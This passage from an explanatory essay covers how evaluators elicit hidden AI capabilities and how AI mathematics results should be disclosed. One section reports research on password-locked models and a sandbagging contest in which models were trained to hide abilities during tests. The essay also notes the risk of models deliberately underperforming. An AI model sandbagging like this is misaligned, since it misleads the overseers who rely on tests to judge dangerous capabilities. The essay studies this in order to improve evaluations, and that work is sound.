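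For example, suppose a model is trained on 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the first 5, at 1 bit each. Each later answer takes 0.1 bits to encode, and so does each answer to a new question after training. The result is 5 + 9.5 − 10 = 4.5 bits, where the 10 is 100 answers at the after-training rate. A model that guesses on the first 60 gets 60 + 4 − 10 = 54 bits. The first model probably had most of the ability already, but a low figure doesn't prove it, because a simple new rule can also take only a few examples to learn.

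For safety, the amount of training needed matters more than whether it counts as teaching. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, using very little data and computing power. Until someone does, the model can look exactly like one that lacks the ability.

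## How do safety evaluators avoid missing an ability?

Safety evaluators try to find hidden abilities before anyone can misuse them. For example, they test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and its developer uses the results to decide which safeguards it needs. If evaluators give the model too little help, they may wrongly conclude that it can't carry out a cyberattack, a problem they call under-elicitation.

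In a safety test, GPT-5 Pro's initial failure on the black-hole equation without a warm-up would offer little reassurance, and its later success after one would be a serious warning. It would hardly matter whether the warm-up or luck explained the success, because an attacker can benefit from either.

### What failures can rule out

Suppose evaluators run a model n times on a dangerous task and it fails every time. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate p that fits this result is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With 100 failures, p could be as high as 3%. A rate that low still matters because attackers can also try more than once, and 100 attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 95% of the time.

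To conclude that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, evaluators need to show that (1 − p)^k is at least 0.95. Combining the two conditions gives

n/k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58

so they need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker might make. This is too strict for tasks where success is hard to recognise. Hackers know when they have broken into a network, but someone with ten laboratory protocols may need weeks to find out which of them works, if any.

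The calculation also assumes that the model's chance of success in real use is no higher than in the test. That requires several things to be true:

- The model made a serious attempt. It didn't refuse, run into a software fault or underperform on purpose.
- It had as large a budget as an attacker would give it.
- Its context was as helpful as any that an attacker would supply.
- Nobody will find a better way to use the model while it remains available.

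More runs can make up for a small error in these assumptions. If a better technique would double a small p, twice as many failed runs are enough to allow for it. But if a warm-up would raise p from one in a million to one half, no practical number of failed runs without the warm-up would reveal the danger. Evaluators therefore need to improve their attempts before adding more.

### Which help to allow

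A safety test may have to allow help from people who know part of the answer, because some attackers will know part of it too. A trained chemist could correct a model's mistakes or supply a step from experience, and a test that forbids this help underestimates what the chemist and the model can do together.

But if the user has to supply the whole solution, the model adds nothing to the danger. The danger it adds depends on how much further people get with it than without it. Evaluators measure this in human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as an internet search.

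The right amount of help also depends on the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the institute takes account of attackers' technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. It cites research in which elicitation improved models by the same amount as training them with 5 to 20 times more computation would have. A well-funded team could therefore do harm with a model that would be harmless in a beginner's hands.

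### Models that hide an ability

Missed abilities are hard to study directly because an evaluator who misses one doesn't know it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further on a limited set of examples, to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

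Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a full solution gives the model more information than one letter. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used.

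If nobody can write good demonstrations, evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead. This method recovered most of the ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct answer to learn from. Evaluators may face this difficulty with future models whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people testing them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless they saw a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A blue team had to identify the two sandbagging models.

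In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of working time and could not train the models. It gave them worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses. One sandbagging model improved less than some honest models, and the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly.

In the second phase, the team could also fine-tune the models. For each task, it trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution by a stronger model. The researchers found that this fully recovered the hidden performance of both sandbagging models, although they confirmed it for one only after the contest. That model, Oak, sandbagged on a set of hacking problems. Giving it the password raised its score by 13 points, prompting by 8, and fine-tuning on one demonstration by about 35.

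The demonstration therefore did more than remove the lock. Honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Some of these gains may have been luck, because the blue team kept whichever stage of training improved the test score most. In tic-tac-toe, the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from the demonstration, and most models came close to a perfect score.

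Even with fine-tuning, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. The team had no time to train any model on a solution to the hacking problems. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it and recommend that developers train models on the task they are testing. A false alarm matters less for this purpose, since an attacker who can fine-tune the model could produce the same improvement.

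Training on a different task is less reliable. The other sandbagging model underperformed on many tests, and a demonstration from one of them usually improved its results on the rest. Oak underperformed only on the hacking problems, and demonstrations from other tests made almost no difference there. Evaluators may therefore need a correct solution to the dangerous task itself or to a very similar one.

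### Is a locked ability like one that needs a warm-up?

A locked model and a model that needs a warm-up can look the same to an evaluator, because both fail when simply asked and succeed when something else is added to the context. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if the model shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For translation from French, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. This definition is close to the reading of "can" that allows help only from someone who doesn't have the answer.

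But training ties the password to a whole type of task, so one demonstration can turn the ability on for thousands of problems. A model that fails to solve x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0 because it doesn't think of substituting y = x² lacks one idea about one problem. Fine-tuning it on a solution to a geometry problem would probably not give it that idea.

Fine-tuning may therefore recover naturally hidden abilities less often than these experiments suggest. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their locked models to perform well when given the password, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a separate experiment, very small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked afterwards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that success on an easily unlocked model is evidence of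 a weak lock, and doesn't show that the method would work on more capable models.

The experiments may understate how much prompting can help. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model to answer multiple-choice questions badly even when the prompt included a correctly answered question. A model that only needs a warm-up has had no such training, so worked examples could help it more.

To test whether fine-tuning can reveal the same abilities as warm-ups, an experimenter could start with problems that a model solves after a warm-up but rarely solves without one. The experimenter would fine-tune the model on solutions to other problems of the same type, then measure again how often it solves the original problems without a warm-up. If that rate didn't rise, fine-tuning would be a poor substitute for trying different warm-ups.

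### Giving the model enough room

A token budget that is too small can also hide an ability. Longer tasks usually take more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network called The Last Ones, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into and get through. The institute reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

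This happened more than once. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and that some took 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't solve any of these tasks.

A large token budget may also make up for a missing warm-up, because an agent can use some of it to solve an easier version of the problem or start again. But early mistakes may stay in the context of a long run, so evaluators with a budget of 30 million tokens should probably try fresh sessions too.

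Tests are sometimes too easy to show what the newest models can't do. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in another set of its cybersecurity tests, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest of these would take a person 12 hours. Evaluators need longer tasks to find such models' limits.

### What the guidance covers

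Most official guidance on these tests is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments by the end of March. In July, nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This document gives more specific advice on elicitation and still links to the NIST draft.

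The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is also optional, but following it is one way for developers to comply with the binding EU AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says the code requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match what likely attackers could do.

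All of this guidance allows for extra attempts or computation. The UK AI Security Institute suggests generating several answers and choosing the best. The International Network advises running each question several times and notes that the number of attempts affects pass@k. The EU code's examples include more computation during the test, better scaffolds and fine-tuning.

Warm-up problems and worked examples get much less attention. They would count as prompt engineering, which the EU code lists, but the elicitation advice from the UK AI Security Institute and the International Network doesn't mention either by name. The institute's closest suggestion is a prompt that encourages the model to break a task into parts. An evaluator could follow this advice carefully without ever giving a model an easier problem first.

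The International Network treats some hints as faults in the test. If a model finds the solution in a leftover file or on the web, its score no longer measures the intended ability, so the network recommends blocking such shortcuts. But a safety test of what an attacker could achieve with the model should allow web access, because attackers can search the web too. A test of how much the model adds should give the same access to a comparison group working without the model.

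Evaluators can also overestimate a model by choosing the best of many prompts. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. If evaluators try 20 prompts and report the highest score, it will average about 63% rather than 50%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure the final score. The same precaution applies to warm-ups. It would also have helped Taylor's blue team, which chose the best stage of training by its score on the final test.

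Evaluators can reasonably ignore a run that failed because a tool crashed. But METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, warns that they will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat genuine failures as accidents too. The International Network recommends reading records of failed runs for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals.

### Safety margins

No test can include techniques that nobody has invented yet, so developers can leave a safety margin. If they think a model becomes dangerous when it completes half of a set of tasks, they might add safeguards once it completes 30%, in case users later find better prompts and tools.

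The EU code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to account for under-elicitation and later improvements. The advice on elicitation from the UK AI Security Institute and the International Network doesn't include a margin. Deciding how large the margin should be is hard. METR published a short research report on measurements that could help, such as how much agents improve through further work after their initial training.

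Margins work best when techniques raise scores gradually. If new tools typically add 5 to 15 points, a margin of 20 is probably enough. But an average over many tasks can hide a large change on one of them. If a warm-up raised a model's chance of solving one dangerous task out of 100 from zero to 80%, the model's average score would rise by less than a point. Evaluators should therefore apply margins to the most dangerous tasks individually.

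### What a report has to include

Outsiders can judge a negative result only if they know how hard the evaluators tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models, often called system cards or model cards. The standard first covers tests about chemical and biological weapons. In mathematics, by contrast, readers mainly need to know how much help a success required.

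To meet the minimum for elicitation, a report must describe the prompts, any tools or scaffold, and how the evaluators generated answers. It must also identify the model version and the safeguards in place. For full credit, it must give details such as the token limit and how the evaluators designed the prompts. Safeguards may hide an ability that returns once someone gets around them, but removing them can make a model perform worse, so McCaslin and colleagues advise testing the model both with and without them.

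The standard doesn't mention warm-ups, but a full description of the prompts would reveal them. In the sample text for an invented model, the evaluators retry poorly answered questions up to three times with different wording and split long laboratory procedures into a series of questions. If the earlier answers stay in the context, the series resembles a chain of warm-ups, except that each question is part of the target problem.

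In another sample, an invented model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with a better scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the lower score would underestimate the model. But the higher score may be too optimistic if the evaluators needed an answer key to choose the best answer.

Published reports already include some details of how evaluators tested a model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. These details help readers judge whether the model had enough tokens and attempts. To judge the effect of priming, readers would also need to know what came before each question and which other contexts the evaluators tried.

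### Is every negative result provisional?

Evaluators can't easily show that a model lacks an ability, because someone might always find a better warm-up. Greenblatt and colleagues largely accept this, since under their definition a model may have a capability that only a hard-to-find prompt would bring out. But if evaluators treated that possibility as proof of danger, every model would fail, and the tests couldn't distinguish a risky model from a safe one.

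The best reply is to make a narrower claim. The International Network notes that elicitation only needs to reach the level of performance relevant to the test's purpose, not the highest level the model could ever reach. METR (2024) likewise tries to avoid being overly conservative in its example protocol for testing autonomous agents. A developer could claim, for example, that three experts spent two weeks on elicitation, gave a particular version of the model up to 50 million tokens per run, and never got it to complete the task. That claim would still be true if someone discovered a new technique next year.

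But it could make the statement much less useful, because the decision to release a model depends on what attackers will be able to do while it is available. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it again when a new technique appears, and add safeguards or withdraw it. If anyone can download the model, the company can't take it back, and users can fine-tune their copies. A developer who plans to release a model for download should therefore test it with fine-tuning and leave a larger safety margin.

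McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state what evidence would overturn their conclusions, and to predict how well models will perform in the near future. A developer could commit to withdrawing the claim if someone who didn't know the solution wrote a warm-up that raised the success rate above 5%. Evaluators could then look for such a warm-up before the release, and other researchers could keep looking afterwards.

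## What should a report of an AI research result disclose?

A safety report has to show that evaluators gave the model enough help. Readers of a research result need to know how much help the model got, because they may otherwise assume it got none. Mathematicians have argued about how to report this since the summer of 2025, when two companies announced results on a contest for school students.

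### The 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. Terence Tao, a mathematician and past gold medalist, responded that what AI can do depends on how people test it, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

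According to the article, for example, AI systems often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, as if several students worked separately and handed in only the best paper.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both disclosed some of the conditions under which their models attempted the 2025 IMO. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who wrote that the model worked under the same rules as the students, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced that it had given its model, Gemini Deep Think, access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and had added general tips on IMO problems to the model's instructions. Gemini's attempt was therefore not strictly cold, though general tips don't reveal the solution to a particular problem. Its announcement did not specify how closely the collected solutions resembled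 the six IMO problems.

*DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* points out that DeepMind's system had needed more help a year earlier, when people had to preprocess the questions by hand and the system ran past the time limit.

Outsiders could not check most of this. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) objects even to the phrase "officially graded", because consulting a few individual graders is not the same as having the contest's officials endorse the grading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes DeepMind's score as officially certified. But a grader can judge only whether a finished proof is correct, not what the model saw before writing it. The blog post therefore asks for an arbiter outside the companies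 to set the conditions and publish them.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already solved all ten, but kept the solutions encrypted and unpublished until about a week later. They invited anyone to try the questions with AI and asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. In their own tests, they gave each model one attempt per question, though they expected they could "coax" better answers by interacting with the models.

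The project's website defined a solution as a proof that an AI produces autonomously. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) quotes the rule, under which the AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea, or "to help it isolate the core of the problem". Read literally, this excludes most warm-up problems that a person chooses, but allows those the model thinks of itself. For example, a person who takes the black hole out of an equation and asks the model about what remains is helping it isolate the core of the problem.

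OpenAI entered a model that it was still training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes several kinds of human involvement:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them.
- They managed an exchange between the model and ChatGPT to check and format the proofs.
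- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by one of the project's mathematicians, calls the human input "strictly against the rules", and The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* also describes the prompting as rule-breaking. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". However, the organisers had called the round an experiment and later wrote that they had not enforced any rules.

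A suggestion to retry a strategy is a borderline case. The strategy may have come from the model, but a person decided it was worth another try. If the model had produced eight strategies, choosing one would supply up to three bits of information. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were. Its staff presumably didn't know the encrypted solutions, so other people without the answer could give the same kind of help. The model might therefore count as able to solve these problems with such help, even though it did not solve them autonomously as First Proof required.

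Feng, Jung and colleagues entered Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. They pasted in the questions unchanged and did not intervene while it worked. They ran two versions on every problem and reported the results of both:

| System | Human involvement | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, tested by the organisers | None after the question | 2 |
| OpenAI's internal model | Suggestions, requests to clarify, choice of attempts | Probably 5 |
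| Aletheia, version A | None after the question | 4 |
| Aletheia, version B | None after the question | 5 |
| Aletheia, better of the two versions | Choice between two answers | 6 |

The figures of 5 and 6 for Aletheia include a proof that only five of seven experts accepted. OpenAI first claimed six solutions but withdrew one after others found it was wrong.

The team published both runs, so readers can see that choosing the better answer added one or two problems to the score. Feng, Jung and colleagues call such selection a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability. OpenAI also chose between attempts, but its statement doesn't give the results of the rejected attempts.

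OpenAI's model also changed during the test. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says the model solved problems 9 and 10 first and at least three more as its training continued. Some failures and successes therefore came from different versions of the model, which makes it hard to tell whether suggestions or training helped.

### Later rounds

For the second round, in mid-2026, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules. Each system had to use publicly available models, work without human interaction, finish within 24 hours, and log all the models' inputs and outputs, including their reasoning. About 30 experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Four systems took part, and at least one of them solved seven of the ten problems.

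The organisers also disclosed that they had picked the problems after trying them on several public models, none of which solved any of the final ten. This made the test harder than a random sample of research questions, so a score on it doesn't estimate how often AI solves such questions.

These rules prevent people from priming a model during the test, but a system can still find helpful context by itself. The second problem resembled one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already solved in a published paper. Three systems solved the second problem, all by adapting his published proof. Several submissions reused his wording and even his labels without citing him. Describing the test as "one question, no human help" would be accurate but would omit that proof, the most useful text the systems had.

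In the third round, held in October, referees scored the citation of earlier work separately. The organisers also introduced negative scores, so that a wrong proof would score lower than no answer. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that uses Astra and other models, solved nine for $1,888. Readers would not know from the scores alone that ProofCouncil cost more than 50 times as much. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) links to the prompts, code and logs for the systems.

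The controlled rounds measure what a system can do without human help once it has been given the question, so they can't show what a mathematician could get from the same model with a good warm-up. To study that, First Proof ran a separate public experiment in June and asked participants for complete transcripts and a record of the tokens or money they had used. It did not check whether their systems had worked autonomously.

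### What the proposed formats record

Most researchers don't have an outside organisation to run their experiments, so readers depend on what they choose to report. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose a rating for each AI-assisted result. One part of the rating is for mathematical significance, from 0 for a student exercise to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. The other is for autonomy:

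- Level H is mainly human work, with minor help from AI.
- Level C is a collaboration to which both sides made essential contributions.
- Level A is work whose core content came from AI, without essential human intervention.

A warm-up problem is hard to place on this scale because the level depends on whether the model needed it. If GPT-5 Pro could have solved the black-hole equation on a second cold attempt, Level A would be reasonable. If it needed the warm-up, Lupsasca's choice of problem was an essential contribution and Level C fits better. Only one cold attempt is on record, so nobody can tell which level is right.

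Other scales define autonomy differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the highest level includes projects in which the researcher supplies partial results, failed strategies and promising directions, then reviews the work periodically. Feng, Trinh and colleagues would probably class many of these projects as collaboration, because the researcher seeds the context and keeps steering. Researchers who claim the highest level of autonomy therefore have to name the scale they are using.

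Feng, Trinh and colleagues also propose human-AI interaction cards, which list the main questions and answers in order and link to the full text. One card describes a paper about eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. A person asked Aletheia to calculate them for one family of mathematical groups, then a second and a third. It solved all three, using variants of the same tools for the last two.

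They rate this paper Level A, but if the questions were asked in one session, each solved case could have served as a warm-up for the next. Readers can see this possibility from the card but not from the rating alone. The card doesn't show where one session ended and another began, so readers have to check the linked prompts and outputs.

*Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025), which is about the largest and smallest numbers in a certain geometric family, instead labels individual passages, with Schmitt's text in blue and AI-generated text in brown. An appendix links to many of the conversations and describes unsuccessful attempts by other models, including false counterexamples and a citation of a paper that doesn't exist.

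Labels like these show who wrote a passage but not where its ideas came from. GPT-5 wrote the proof about the largest number, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the one about the smallest. Gemini's proof refers to a step in GPT-5's and applies the same reasoning in reverse, so Gemini very likely had GPT-5's proof in its context. Both passages carry the same label, although only Gemini's started from a proof of a closely related result.

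| Format | What it can reveal about priming | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Whether the researchers thought human help was essential | What came before the target problem |
| Interaction card | The order of the main questions | Failed attempts and breaks between sessions |
| Paragraph labels | Who wrote each passage | Where its ideas came from |
| Full transcript | Every message in one session | Other sessions and what the user knew |

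A full transcript is the most informative of these, but it can still mislead. If Lupsasca had published only an accurate transcript of his second session, readers would not have known about the failed cold attempt.

### Objections to disclosure

Keeping complete records can be a lot of work. Feng, Trinh and colleagues say that one of their collaborations was too messy to replicate exactly, and they don't expect every project to fit on a card. They suggest that researchers publish at least the prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential new ideas. This would reduce the work, but it could leave out a warm-up if the essential idea only appeared later.

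Saving chats automatically is usually easier than reconstructing them later. After First Proof's first round, OpenAI added an appendix with examples that "aim to simulate" its staff's interactions with the model. Readers can get an idea of the method from simulated prompts, but can't use them to check whether a particular message contained a hint. Researchers can make that check possible by exporting each chat when it ends. Since few people will read hundreds of pages of logs, researchers can put a short card in the paper and link to the full logs, much as Schmitt did.

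Companies may also want to keep their models' reasoning private. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts. The same ten came with what OpenAI called reasoning traces, which Leech and colleagues say were compressed summaries. The release did include the number of attempts, which many reports omit, and gave the average computation per result as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

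Readers can learn a lot about priming without seeing the model's private reasoning, because warm-ups, supplied papers and encouraging messages are all part of the input, which the user can publish. Anthropic published the researcher's messages about AES, for example. Reasoning is more useful for finding out whether a model looked up an answer. When some of Aletheia's solutions to problems by Paul Erdős turned out to exist in the literature, Feng, Trinh and colleagues searched its reasoning for signs of copying. A list of the web pages a model opened would provide some of the same evidence without revealing its reasoning. Neither the list nor the reasoning can rule out that the model learned the solution in training.

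It can also be unclear whether a person or an AI deserves credit for an idea. In Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, asks how anyone can separate the human and AI contributions once people are involved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues note that AI companies gain from exaggerating what their models did, and that mathematicians may exaggerate it too because AI attracts attention to their papers.

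A disclosure can avoid much of this argument by recording what happened instead of dividing up the credit. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a case in which some people thought an AI's proof had used a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant that the AI had not solved the problem autonomously. Kevin Barreto, who had announced the proof, settled the question by clarifying that nobody had supplied the observation. A published prompt would have let others check this.

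A named person should also take responsibility for the disclosure, even if an AI wrote the whole proof. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a list of attempts is complete or that the person who chose a warm-up didn't know the answer. Feng, Trinh and colleagues argue that only people should be authors of mathematics papers, because only people can take responsibility for the contents. But OpenAI released its manuscripts in October without naming any human authors, as Liu notes.

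### A minimal list

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes a general conjecture about AI in mathematics that leaves several things open. Some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks at some expense, with some human supervision, some success rate and some level of quality. A useful report has to fill in these details. For a result that may have depended on priming, it should include at least six things:

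1. **All attempts, including failures.** The report should give the number of runs on the target problem, which of them were cold, and how each ended.
2. **Exact prompts.** These include uploaded files and any instructions the researchers added. The model version and its access to tools or the web belong here too.
3. **Who chose the warm-up and what they knew.** The person may have known the full solution, suspected its form or had no idea. The same question applies to papers and suggestions.
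4. **Material carried between sessions.** This covers summaries and notes, as well as anything that a chatbot's memory feature adds automatically.
5. **Compute.** The report should give tokens, cost or running time for every attempt, including warm-ups and failures.
6. **Selection of results.** Readers need to know who picked the reported answer, how many answers they picked it from, and how many other problems the researchers tried.

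A report should disclose how many problems the system attempted. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could judge 200 of them right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Someone who saw only those 13 might think the system was reliable, although they covered fewer than 2% of the problems.

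None of the four formats requires researchers to disclose what the helper knew, even though that knowledge can determine whether the same message is a hint or harmless encouragement.

Compute figures also need units that outsiders can use. Feng, Jung and colleagues reported the compute Aletheia used on each First Proof problem as a multiple of what it used on an earlier Erdős problem. Readers can tell that problem 7 used by far the most compute, but they can't work out what it would cost to repeat the run. Costs in First Proof's later rounds were reported in dollars.

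Researchers only need to describe what they did, so they can complete the list even if they can't afford more runs. "One cold attempt, no repeats" is a complete answer to the first item, even though it is weak evidence that the model needed help.

### The list applied to the black-hole experiment

Lupsasca's account in the GPT-5 collection already contains more than many reports do. It mentions the failed attempt, the warm-up and the time spent on each answer. His later interviews supply some further details. The six entries would look roughly like this:

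| Entry | What Lupsasca reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One cold failure, then one success after a warm-up | Any repeat of either attempt, or confirmation that there were none |
| Prompts | The questions about both equations; the model was GPT-5 Pro | A check of whether the model searched the web |
| Choice of warm-up | Lupsasca chose it and already knew the solution; the podcast adds that Mark Chen suggested trying an easier problem | An independent choice by someone who didn't know the solution |
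| Material carried over | The warm-up and its answer stayed in the context; the failed attempt was in another session | Little, if the two chats shared no memory |
| Compute | About 5 minutes cold, 10 on the warm-up and 18 on the final answer | Tokens or cost, and a longer cold attempt |
| Selection | The result appeared in a collection of experiments with GPT-5 | The number of other problems and warm-ups that people tried |

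Lupsasca could have filled some of these gaps with a few sentences, for example by saying whether he had tried the cold problem again and whether web search was on. Filling the others would have required experiments that nobody seems to have run, such as trying an independently chosen warm-up or a longer cold attempt.

Readers most need the missing cold attempts in order to decide whether the warm-up helped, and they most need the missing web-search check in order to decide whether GPT-5 Pro derived the symmetries or looked them up. The number of other problems tried would help them judge the collection as a whole.

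News stories rarely have room for all six entries, but one sentence could have covered the main ones: "GPT-5 Pro failed on its only reported attempt without a warm-up, then found the symmetries after solving an easier version of the problem chosen by a physicist who already knew the answer."
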